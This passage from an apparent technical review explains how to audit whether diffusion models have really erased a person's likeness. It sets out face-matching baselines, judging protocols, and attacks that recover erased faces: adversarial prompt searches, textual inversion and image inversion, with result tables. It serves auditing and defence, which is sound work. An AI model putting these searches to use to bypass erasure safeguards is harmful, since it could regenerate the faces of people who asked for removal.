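$$\text{expected false matches} = \sum_j \text{FMR}_j\, n_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of images that show people from group $j$, and $\text{FMR}_j$ is the rate at which they falsely match the target person. Suppose the target is a woman in her sixties. Of 10,000 baseline images, 9,000 show people unlike her, with a false-match rate of one in 10,000, and 1,000 show women of her age and ancestry, with a rate of one in 100. The baseline yields 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 false matches, close to the nominal rate of one in 1,000. But if her name leads the erased model to generate only women like her, 10,000 test images will yield about 100 false matches, roughly nine times the baseline, even if the model never depicts her. The baseline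 prompts should therefore specify the target person's approximate age, sex and appearance.

If the model still produces the person's face for general descriptions, a baseline from the same model contains true likenesses, and subtracting it hides them. A negative control avoids this problem. Testers should use both where they can.

Repeated attempts also inflate the count. If a test allows 50 images per prompt and succeeds when any of them matches, a false-match rate of one in 1,000 per image becomes $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9% per prompt. Comparing each image with ten reference photographs and keeping the best score also raises the false-match rate, though by less than ten independent comparisons would, because the photographs resemble each other. The threshold and the baseline have to apply to the whole procedure, including every retry.

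Relatives are harder to tell apart. NIST runs a separate test of whether programs can tell a person from their twin (listed in slides by Grother under "Same person, or twin?"). If the target person has a twin, or a sibling who looks very like them, the tester should score the relative's photographs against the references before starting. If those photographs pass the threshold, the program cannot tell the two apart, and raising the threshold until it can may also exclude real likenesses of the target person.

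### Human raters and vision-language models

Human judgement comes closest to what the test is meant to measure, but it can be wrong. Raters can recognise a celebrity from memory, but strangers judging images of a private person have to compare an unfamiliar face with photographs. Friends and relatives know the face much better, but they may care about the result, and they may see a likeness where there is none once they know what the test is about. Researchers who inspect the output of their own method, as Xiang and colleagues did with their eight images, have an interest in not finding a likeness.

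Hiding the source of each image helps with both kinds of bias. Raters can receive shuffled, unlabeled images from the erased model, the baseline and the positive control, without the program's scores, because people may defer to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking even though surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

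Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can examine far more images than people can. Researchers have used them more for other kinds of content than for faces. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5 classify artistic styles but kept the GIPHY detector for celebrities. A vision-language model might identify someone from a microphone, a costume or a background instead of the face, so its error rates on faces need measuring before anyone relies on it.

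The choice of judge can greatly change the results, as tests for nudity show. Farashah and colleagues scored the same images from an unmodified FLUX model with NudeNet, which detects body parts, and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety. On one set of prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. The researchers reasonably added LlavaGuard after noticing that NudeNet was flagging clothed people. But a tester who may change judges after seeing the results can also pick the one that gives the better number.

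Xiang and colleagues guarded against this in their nudity tests. They combined the two programs into one rule, chose its thresholds using 83 labelled images with the source hidden, and then applied it unchanged to every model. The rule wrongly flagged none of the 64 negatives in that set but missed four of the 19 positives. A rule tends to perform better on the images used to choose it than on new ones, and 64 negatives are far too few to establish a false-match rate of one in 1,000. A face test could follow the same procedure with more images and a separate set for checking the rule.

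### A scoring protocol for a private person

If the person is not on any detector's list, the test needs the following steps, most of which come before the tester sees any output from the erased model.

1. The tester collects perhaps ten or more photographs from different years, angles and lighting, and the person confirms that each one shows them. If a test uses photographs to search for an embedding or starting noise, the tester keeps those out of the scoring set. Otherwise the test may reward copying a particular photograph.

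2. The tester fixes the recognition program, the threshold and the rule for combining scores across photographs. The threshold comes from comparisons with other people of similar age, sex and ancestry, including generated faces and any close relatives. Comparisons among the person's own photographs give a first estimate of the misses.

3. The tester runs the full procedure, with the same number of images and retries, on a negative control and on matched prompts without the name. The original model may never have been able to draw a private person, so it may not serve as a positive control. With the person's consent, a tester can train a separate copy of the model on their photographs, check that the judge recognises the results, and delete the copy afterwards.

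4. For every set of images, the tester reports the share that contain a face, the recovery rate among all images and the recovery rate among images with a face. Faceless images stay in the total.

5. At least two people who know the target person, and some who do not, review every image above the threshold and a random sample of those below it. They work separately, from a shuffled set that includes the controls. The sample below the threshold matters because it may contain caricatures, profiles and other likenesses that the program missed. The tester publishes the program's count and the raters' count side by side, along with the number of images on which the raters disagreed.

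## Testing with prompts

The simplest test of the name claim is to type the target person's name, generate a batch of pictures and score them. Harder tests provide evidence about the text claim by leaving the name out or having a computer search for wording that brings the face back.

### The plain name

The difficulty of a name test depends on the words around the name. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) tests the erasure of a single actor with 1,000 prompts of graded complexity. The simplest repeat the baseline erasure methods' training prompts, so passing them shows only that an erasure works on its own training examples. More complex prompts put the actor in a scene with someone else.

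Shi and colleagues erased Bill Clinton from an image model and tested it with prompts that also named a second celebrity, whom the model should still draw. Their prompts follow an earlier protocol that keeps a prompt only if the unmodified model draws both people well enough for the GIPHY detector to identify each with at least 99% confidence. This gives the test a positive control, because every prompt produced the target person before the erasure.

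*GEM* (2026) tests celebrity names on FLUX and has Gemini, a Google model, judge whether each picture shows the person. Only an answer containing "yes" counts as a likeness. The paper calls this rule conservative, but it makes a test of erasure easier to pass, because Gemini's refusal to identify a real person counts as no likeness.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of prompts, with 16,000 for each of 33 concepts, ten of which are celebrities. For each concept, a language model listed attributes and wrote about 10,000 detailed prompts that combine up to three of them. Another 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of these prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The last 1,000 came from Ring-A-Bell, an automated search described below. The researchers applied seven suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored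 the celebrity images with the GIPHY detector.

| Method | English prompts | Translated prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 62.8% | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 12.8% | 4.6% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Receler | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
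| MACE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

These recovery rates are averages over ten people, so Concept Ablation's 2.2% could mean that one celebrity appears in 22% of images and the other nine in none. Anyone using such a test to check for a particular person needs that person's rate.

Translation made little difference to most methods, but it raised the rate almost sixfold for Concept Ablation, which trains a model to respond to a name as it would to a more general term. Celebrities' names are mostly spelled the same in these five languages, so the unfamiliar wording around the name probably caused the increase. HUB has no prompts in Arabic, Chinese or any other script that would change how the name is written. A tester should add such prompts for anyone whose name commonly appears in another script.

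### Descriptions without the name

*EMMA* tests whether a description can make a model depict a person who has been erased from it. Its 50 celebrities come from the GIPHY detector's list, excluding those Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each celebrity, based on distinctive traits, careers and cultural impact, and each prompt produced 30 images. To check that the descriptions pointed to the right people, four English speakers read a sample covering ten celebrities and chose the person each one described from five candidates. They chose correctly 93% of the time.

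Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognised likeness in 89.7% of images when given a person's name, but in only 4.0% when given a short description of the person and 7.5% when given a long one. After ESD, the rates for descriptions fell to 0.8% and 2.1%. These low rates are weak evidence that the erasure worked because, as *EMMA* acknowledges, there was almost nothing to remove. After Concept Ablation, the rate for short descriptions was 9.3%, higher than before erasure, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points mean little here.

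Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, avoided this problem by choosing indirect prompts that produced the concept in the unmodified model. They used 11 methods to erase 18 concepts, including Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel. Most methods still worked for the four people when the prompts were rephrased, although some failed on certain rephrasings for Trump. Rephrased prompts recovered artistic styles much more easily.

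Their scores are hard to convert into recovery rates. An image scores zero if two programs both find the person in it. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the picture the unmodified model made from the same prompt. The average for people ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, depending on the method. An average of 0.6 could mean that some images showed the person, or that none did and the rest of the scene had changed.

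Newer models may respond to descriptions much better than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fuchi and Takagi note that larger text encoders help a model follow instructions more accurately. Even if descriptions failed on that 2022 model, a developer can't assume they are harmless with newer ones.

A person may also be known by a nickname, stage name, former name or alternative spelling, as Thandiwe Newton's case showed, and these need testing too. *EMMA* tries synonyms for objects but not for celebrities, on the grounds that proper nouns have none. A tester can list the person's other names, along with their best-known roles and offices, and try each one on the original model. Only those that produce the person's likeness there can show whether the erasure covers them.

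Developers can't rely on a method's benchmark score instead of testing their own model. After Concept Ablation, *EMMA* found a recovery rate of 29.0% with the plain name, while Moon and colleagues found 2.2% with their English prompts. The two groups used different celebrities, prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion. Erasing a concept took about nine minutes in one study and an hour in the other, on different hardware.

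### Automated search

A prompt reaches the text encoder as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An automated search uses optimisation to look for the sequence that brings the erased model closest to drawing the target, changing the tokens but not the model's weights.

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, measure closeness by comparing the erased model with the original. They have the original generate a picture of the unwanted content from a prompt $c$, then add noise to the picture's latent to get $z_t$. Both models predict the noise in $z_t$, and the search looks for a prompt $c'$ that gives the erased model the same prediction as the original:

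$$\min_{c'}\;\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c')\rVert^2$$

As before, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the erased model's. In the earlier example of ESD, the original model predicted 0.5 for one number in the array when given the name, and the erased model predicted −0.1. The squared gap is 0.36, and a prompt that moved the erased model's prediction to 0.4 would reduce the squared gap to 0.01.

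The search can't move gradually from one token to another because there are no tokens in between, so the program keeps an adjustable list of numbers for each position in the prompt. In each round, it replaces every list with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, measures the gap using those tokens, and calculates how to adjust the lists to shrink the gap. The result is a prompt that anyone could type, though it may read as gibberish.

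Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, do without the original model. Their search, UnlearnDiffAtk, needs only a picture $x$ of the erased content, which can come from the internet. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures, because a prompt that describes a picture well helps the model predict the noise added to it. If $E(c)$ is the average squared error with prompt $c$, and all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $c'$ describes the picture is

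$$p_\theta(c' \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(c')}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}, \qquad E(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The search aims to maximise this probability. Calculating the error for every competing prompt would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues use a mathematical bound that lets them drop the competitors and minimise $E(c')$ alone. This is the loss from the model's original training, except that the search varies the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. It adds three to five tokens in front of an ordinary prompt.

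Both searches are white-box, since they need the erased model's weights to calculate how to adjust the prompt. Chin and colleagues' method also needs the original model, and the two models must be similar enough in design for their noise predictions to be comparable.

Ring-A-Bell, which Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, is a black-box search. It needs a text encoder but not the model under test. The tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept, and averages the differences between their embeddings:

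$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder and $N$ is the number of pairs. The vector $\hat c$ represents the concept apart from any particular sentence. The search adds a multiple of it, $\eta\hat c$, to the embedding of a harmless prompt $P$ and looks for real tokens $\hat P$ whose embedding comes closest to the sum:

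$$\min_{\hat P}\;\lVert f(\hat P) - (f(P)+\eta\,\hat c)\rVert^2$$

Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts, repeatedly recombining and altering the best candidates. The tester prepares all the prompts before trying them on the erased model, which can even be a live service. Because the search gets no feedback from that model, it cannot switch to other embeddings if the erasure covers the ones it targets.

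### What the searches have found

Zhang and colleagues tested artistic styles, objects and unsafe content, but not people. On a model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, 50 ordinary prompts brought the style back 2% of the time, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 32%. When an image counted as a success if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions, the rates were 16% with the ordinary prompts and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Chin and colleagues' method did about as well on this model (30% on the first measure and 78% on the second) but took roughly a third longer per prompt.

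In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing ordinary objects and animals, such as airplanes. They generated 150 images per category from plain prompts and compared them with images from prompts found by Ring-A-Bell. The rate at which the erased concept reappeared rose from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE. It barely changed for Receler, from 15.0% to 14.8%, which trains against such prompts during erasure.

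HUB found the opposite for celebrities, with Ring-A-Bell prompts recovering fewer of them from ESD than ordinary prompts did (3.6% against 8.5%). Part of the reason seems to be that Ring-A-Bell is worse at specifying a face than an airplane. With unmodified models, Ring-A-Bell prompts produced the concept about as often as plain prompts in M-ErasureBench (95.0% against 96.1%), but they produced celebrities less often in HUB (43.7% against 62.8%). A low recovery rate with Ring-A-Bell is therefore weak evidence that a face has been erased.

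Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of six methods. They then ran a stronger search for prompts that could bring the celebrities back, using UnlearnDiffAtk and a white-box version of Ring-A-Bell.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk (50 images) | Ring-A-Bell (250 images) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 16.0% |
| UCE | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | 38% | 14.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0.0% |
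| DES | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | 4% | 0.8% |

UCE had the best celebrity results in HUB, with a recovery rate of 0.1% on all three kinds of prompt. In another experiment, which erased ten people at once, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered a likeness in 76% of images and Ring-A-Bell in 8.4%. UCE may have been weaker there than in HUB, which erased one concept at a time, but that can't explain the gap between the two attacks, since both were tested in the same experiment. A developer who tried only Ring-A-Bell would have greatly underestimated how often the model could still produce a likeness.

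AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA all change the text encoder, and all three did well. The differences between them are too small to rank them, since 4% of 50 images is two images and 6% is three. TEA leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so anyone with the weights can undo the erasure by putting the original encoder back. Its result is therefore good evidence for the text claim on a hosted service, but TEA gives very little protection if the weights are released publicly.

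A single prompt that reliably produces the person refutes the claim that the model cannot depict them from text, however odd the wording. The tester must first rule out false matches and check that the search used to find the prompt didn't supply the face. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts using a picture of the target, so the prompt it finds could contain information about the face. The vocabulary of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 49,000 tokens, so three tokens can carry as much information as 47 yes-or-no answers, and about 20 are enough to pick one face out of a million. Running the same search with a photograph of someone the model never learned would show whether the model can use that information. The low attack success rates for AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA are some evidence that a picture alone is not enough, although those methods might also block the search from passing on a stranger's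 face.

A pass shows only that this search found nothing with the attempts and computing time it was given. Someone else might succeed with more tokens, different starting tokens or a better algorithm. A test that generates fewer images is also less able to detect a low recovery rate. Even so, passing a white-box search is much better evidence than passing a list of handwritten prompts. This applies to hosted services too, because the developer can run the search even though users can't, and users could type any prompt it finds.

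### Damage to other people's likenesses

A model that can no longer draw faces at all would pass every one of these tests, so a low recovery rate can be misleading. Selective Amnesia reduced the rate for HUB's celebrities to 0.2%, but it also damaged the model's ability to draw other things. Moon and colleagues prompted each model with 100 dictionary words whose embeddings lie close to the erased name's. The unmodified model drew the right thing in 48.2% of images, compared with 9.9% for the Selective Amnesia models, 20.4% for ESD and 42.9% for Concept Ablation.

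Testing with dictionary words reveals little about faces, so a tester should also check whether the model can still depict other people. *EMMA* tests 15 random celebrities and the five whom ChatGPT named as most similar to the erased one. The unmodified model produced a recognised likeness of the random people in 78.7% of images and of the similar people in 82.2%. After ESD, the rate for random people was almost unchanged at 78.1%, but the rate for similar people fell to 68.6%, a drop that a test on random celebrities alone would have missed. After MACE, the rates were 89.9% for random people and 89.5% for similar ones. Both are higher than the unmodified model's, which may reflect differences in how the images were generated rather than any benefit from erasure.

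*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes the unintended changes to other people's pictures to the facial structure that different identities share within a model. The paper measures how much pictures of other celebrities change after Bruce Lee is erased, using FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images. With an earlier method called AdaVD, the distance was between 5 and 7 for Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway, but 13.11 for Tom Cruise. The paper's own method, CARE, reduced the distance for Cruise to 5.89. FID doesn't show whether any of them became unrecognisable, but it shows that one person's pictures can change much more than others'. The people to check therefore include relatives, lookalikes and anyone who shares part of the target person's name, as well as a random sample.

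Erasing more people also makes the model worse at depicting the people it should keep. Farashah and colleagues tested 100 celebrities who were meant to stay in the model. The detector recognised them in 89.8% of the original model's images, in 89.7% after TEA erased one person and in 82.6% after it erased ten.

The researchers combine erasure and retention in a single score:

$$H = \frac{2\,(1-r)\,k}{(1-r)+k}$$

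Here $r$ is the recovery rate for the erased people and $k$ is the recognition rate for everyone else. A model that can't draw anyone recognisably has $k=0$ and scores zero. But a high $k$ can make up for incomplete erasure. With ten people erased, GLoCE scored slightly higher than TEA because it did less damage to depictions of other people, even though the detector still recognised the erased people in 5.2% of its images, against less than 1% for TEA. A developer might reasonably prefer GLoCE, but the ten people who asked for removal would not, so a test report should give $r$ and $k$ separately.

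## Finding an embedding that brings the face back

The earlier searches had to produce a prompt made of real tokens. Someone who has the model's weights can instead feed in any embedding. *Textual inversion* uses photographs of the target person to search for an embedding that makes the model depict that person. This tests the part of the input claim about embeddings.

### How the search works

Textual inversion began as a way to personalise image models, for example so that a user could ask for pictures of one particular object they own. The tester adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and gives it an arbitrary embedding $v$. The program adds noise to a photograph of the target person, runs the erased model with a short caption containing the made-up word, and adjusts $v$ so that the model predicts the noise more accurately. It repeats this with different photographs, noise and steps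 to find

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for the caption. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and only $v$ changes. The tester then uses the made-up word in a prompt, generates images from fresh starting noise and scores them.

UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the same quantity, but its search is narrower because it must produce real tokens, as *SuMa* explains. Each embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of 768 numbers, and the vocabulary contains about 49,000 such lists. Textual inversion can use any of them or any point in between, and it can move there in small steps. One new embedding can't reproduce every string of several real tokens, but in practice a model that withstands textual inversion seems to withstand UnlearnDiffAtk too. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded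 only 1.52% of the time against a model trained in *SuMa* to withstand textual inversion.

### Seven methods and two actors

Pham and colleagues ran this test on seven suppression methods, all that had been published for Stable Diffusion by September 2023, to their knowledge. Five change the model's weights. The other two, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, only steer the model away from the unwanted name while it generates an image. For the tests on people, the researchers suppressed Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and learned an embedding for each actor from 25 photographs. They then generated 500 images with the actor's name and 500 with the learned embedding, and scored both sets with the GIPHY detector.

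| Method | Pitt, name | Pitt, embedding | Jolie, name | Jolie, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 90.2% | – | 91.6% | – |
| ESD | 0.0% | 61.2% | 0.8% | 60.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.6% | 52.8% | 0.0% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 65.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 3.2% | 73.6% | 0.6% | 79.6% |
| Negative prompts | 43.2% | 71.4% | 46.2% | 75.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 4.8% | 71.8% | 5.2% | 72.8% |
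| Selective Amnesia | 0.0% | 66.6% | 9.6% | 67.7% |

The average recovery rate rose from about 8% to about 66%. (The second figure is 67.13% in the paper's text, but the numbers in its table average 65.6%.) Random detector errors can't explain a rise that large, although the detector may have counted some lookalikes as matches. Pham and colleagues asked people to rate the artistic styles in their study but relied on the detector to judge the faces.

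The ESD models for the actors are described as ESD-x in the paper's main text but as ESD-u in an appendix, so the ESD figures can't be assigned to either version with confidence. The researchers ran UCE without the part that protects other concepts, which should make erasure easier, but the faces still came back.

The standard search failed against negative prompts, so Pham and colleagues instead looked for an embedding that made the steered prediction match what ordinary guidance would predict for the actor's name. They also had to adapt the search for Safe Latent Diffusion. Its strongest setting remained the hardest to overcome, though that setting can completely change what a picture shows. A tester who had run only the standard search would have reported that negative prompts passed. The tester therefore needs to know which suppression method the developer used and choose a test that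 suits it.

Pham and colleagues inferred that all seven methods acted as input filters. Developers train and evaluate an erased model on the name and similar wording, so the model learns to respond differently to those inputs. The parts that turn a suitable embedding into the face stay in place, and the search finds an embedding that the filter doesn't cover. The search failed in a few cases, but those models could also produce poor images from prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

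As further evidence, Pham and colleagues showed that embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced his style in the original model. This result would be expected if erasure had not changed what those embeddings do, but also if the embeddings described the style well enough for any version of Stable Diffusion to draw it.

### Whether the photographs supply the face

That second possibility is the main objection to the test. Textual inversion is meant to let a model depict things it was never trained on, so the embedding may be supplying the face from the photographs. Even if each of its 768 numbers stored only one yes-or-no answer, the embedding could hold far more than the 20 or so answers needed to single out a face. The developer could fairly reply that the same search would have produced a stranger's face.

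Pham and colleagues tried to answer this by testing whether textual inversion can produce things a model has not learned. In their first check, they learned embeddings for four film characters. They searched LAION-5B, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion's training data, and found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for the last two.

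The second check was better controlled. It compared two small diffusion models trained from scratch on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Textual inversion reproduced zeros less well on the model trained without them.

These checks show that textual inversion can't make every model draw every subject, but they don't show whether it can recover a face. The paper presents both results as example pictures without recovery rates, and worse results don't mean that recovery never works. The film check compares only two characters with two others, and their costumes may not be equally hard to draw. The digit model was trained on only nine shapes, and a zero isn't a blend of those nine. A general image model is trained on a vast number of faces, and a stranger's face consists of features that it draws all the time. Textual inversion could easily fail on the missing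 digit and still succeed on an unfamiliar face.

A later experiment in *SuMa* erased Elon Musk, David Beckham and Adam Lambert by changing only the cross-attention layers, and textual inversion brought them back in 73%, 69% and 57% of images. The learned embeddings for people did not work in the original model, although it could draw all three from their names. This suggests that the embeddings did not contain complete descriptions of the faces that both models could use, but it does not show where the faces came from. The erasure had changed the matrices that convert embeddings into keys and values. An embedding fitted to the new matrices gives different keys and values with the old ones, so it could fail in the original model even if it held much of the information about the face.

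Better evidence comes from erased models on which the search usually fails. If about 25 photographs were always enough to supply a face, textual inversion should succeed on any model that can still draw people. In tests described below, it recovered the three celebrities in only 2% of images from models treated with STEREO and 9% from models treated with *SuMa*'s own method, so the photographs alone were clearly not enough there. However, both methods train against embeddings found by textual inversion, so they may have stopped photographs from supplying a face as they normally would.

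A more direct answer to the objection would be to run the same search on several strangers who resemble the target but were not in the training data. Suppose the target's face came back in 60% of images. If the strangers' faces appeared in only 20%, the model would probably still retain some information about the target. If they also appeared in 60%, the result would not be evidence of that.

### Erasure that resists the search

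Developers of erasure methods soon began testing them against textual inversion. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) reports that a mild change to the weights stopped a concept from appearing when prompts named it, but textual inversion still recovered the concept. A stronger change prevented that recovery, though it may also make unrelated pictures worse.

*SuMa* measures this trade-off for Musk, Beckham and Lambert. With every erasure method in the table, the plain name produced the person in at most 6% of images. FID, a statistical distance between sets of images, here indicates the quality of images from unrelated prompts. A lower FID is better.

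| Method | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 91% | 86% | 17.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 87% | 79% | 18.2 |
| MACE | 89% | 65% | 16.7 |
| RACE | 78% | 47% | 24.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 77% | 52% | 17.5 |
| DUO | 73% | 67% | 17.3 |
| STEREO | 2% | 3% | 26.3 |
| SuMa | 9% | 18% | 17.9 |

RACE and AdvUnlearn train the model against prompts like those UnlearnDiffAtk finds. They resisted that attack well for artistic styles, but much less well for faces. DUO, which was designed to remove nudity, learns from pairs of unwanted and edited pictures.

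*SuMa* offers an explanation for STEREO's success. Erasing one learned embedding also disabled others pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more), but a new search found an embedding with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 that still produced the concept. The paper concludes that a concept occupies a whole subspace (all the combinations of several embeddings) rather than a single point. When STEREO's final step was applied to two embeddings from successive searches, textual inversion still succeeded 85.32% of the time, compared with 3.21% for three embeddings.

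SuMa therefore collects several embeddings $u_j$ of the person and moves their effects into a nearby "reference" subspace. The main part of its objective is

$$L = \sum_j \lVert W c(u_j) - P\,W c(u_j)\rVert^2$$

where $W$ is one of the matrices that produce keys and values, and $P$ replaces its output with the closest combination of reference outputs. The references come from early in the same searches, when the embedding produces something more general, such as a man who isn't Musk. References from slightly later in the search, which lie closer to the target, raised the recovery rate for people from 9% to 67%. A replacement that resembles the target too closely leaves the person recoverable. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another cost, since training against embeddings optimised on more samples makes erasure more complete but takes more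 computation.

VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't search for embeddings at all. It adds noise to a picture of the target person to get $z_t$, then trains the model to predict the noise that would lead back to the edited picture of someone else, $z_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

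Suppose one number in the original picture's latent is 1, the noise is 0.5 and the two coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6, so $z_t$ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the edited picture's latent has 0.25 there, the new target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 0.5. VisualErase trains the model towards this target both with the caption and with a blank prompt, so the change doesn't depend only on the person's name. Textual inversion was among the seven attacks that recovered Taylor Swift in at most 8% of images.

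Such low rates depend partly on how strong the search is. Xiang and colleagues' version of textual inversion produced Van Gogh's style in 8% of images from ESD and 0% from VisualErase, but in only 60% from the unmodified model. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, recovered it in 99.8% of images from ESD. They used a different classifier and a less restricted search, which adjusts the text encoder's output for the whole prompt instead of one embedding going into it. A test report should therefore include the search's success rate on the unmodified model.

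Beerens and colleagues also started their search from many random points and found a working embedding near each one. Blocking known embeddings one at a time therefore seems unlikely to work for ordinary erasure methods, but the researchers didn't test STEREO or SuMa. They also didn't compare against a model that was never trained on Van Gogh's work, so some of the style may have come from the pictures used in the search.

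If a method changes only the text encoder, the input claim can be refuted without a search. Beerens and colleagues point out that a working embedding must exist because the rest of the model is unchanged. The original encoder's output for the person's name is one such embedding. This applies to TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, even though it did well against prompt searches. A method that resists embeddings can still fail against other inputs. For example, Xiang and colleagues recovered celebrities erased with STEREO by searching for starting noise.

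### Who can run the test

Textual inversion is a white-box test, because the program must calculate how each change to the embedding affects the error. An outside auditor can run it on a model with public weights, or on a private one if the developer grants access, but users of a closed service can't. Those users also can't enter an embedding, so finding one that produces the face doesn't refute a claim that text prompts to that service can't produce it.

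A tester who has the original model but not the erased one can learn the embedding on the original and pass it to whoever runs the erased model. Weng and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of object and animal, learning each embedding from a single picture. Embeddings learned on the erased model itself brought the concept back in 91.1% of images for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. Embeddings transferred from the original model did so in 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4%. Adding slight random noise to the pictures before learning the embeddings raised the transferred rates to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but barely changed Receler's. If faces behave similarly, an auditor who relies on transferred embeddings could miss much of what the erased model can still produce.

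## Probing through starting noise, partial images and internal activity

An embedding enters the network through the cross-attention layers, which many erasure methods change. A tester who has the weights can avoid this route by leaving the prompt blank and choosing the starting noise. In *image inversion*, the tester takes a picture of the target person and searches for starting noise from which the erased model reproduces the picture. This search tests the part of the input claim about starting noise.

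### Tracing a picture back to noise

Image inversion runs the generation process backwards. The encoder turns the picture into a latent, $z_0$. The program then computes which slightly noisier latent, $z_1$, the erased model would have cleaned up into $z_0$, then which $z_2$ would have led to $z_1$, and so on until it reaches $z_T$ at the noisy end. It then runs the same erased model forwards from $z_T$ with a blank prompt, and a judge decides whether the finished picture shows the person.

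With DDIM, the sampling procedure that adds no randomness along the way, every step should satisfy

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed coefficients. The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides, because the network needs $z_t$ before it can predict the noise in it. Standard inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. Each error is small, but with a blank prompt the errors build up, and the result can miss the subject even on an unerased model. Putting the person's name in the prompt would help on an ordinary model, but on an erased one it triggers the suppression. TINA, a method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2026, keeps the prompt blank and adjusts $z_t$ at each step until the two sides of the equation agree.

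Rusanovsky and colleagues had already inverted pictures of erased concepts in 2024. They tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, but no people, and they guided the search with captions. They also asked how likely the recovered noise was. Their score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so a lower score means likelier noise:

$$-\log p(z_T) = \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert^2$$

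$D$ is the number of entries in the array, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only the sum of squares varies, so the score depends on the overall size of the numbers, not their arrangement. Random draws average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The noise for one church picture scored about 23,050. The researchers then cut the same picture into small patches and shuffled them. The noise for the shuffled picture scored about 23,890, roughly seven standard deviations above the average, and the model reproduced that picture poorly.

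Rusanovsky and colleagues offer this contrast as evidence that inversion is not too powerful for the task. This evidence is modest, because an array of zeros gets the best possible score but produces a poor picture. They also found at least ten clearly different arrays for each picture they examined more closely, so a developer could not solve the problem by blocking one array per picture.

### Three celebrities and two erasure methods

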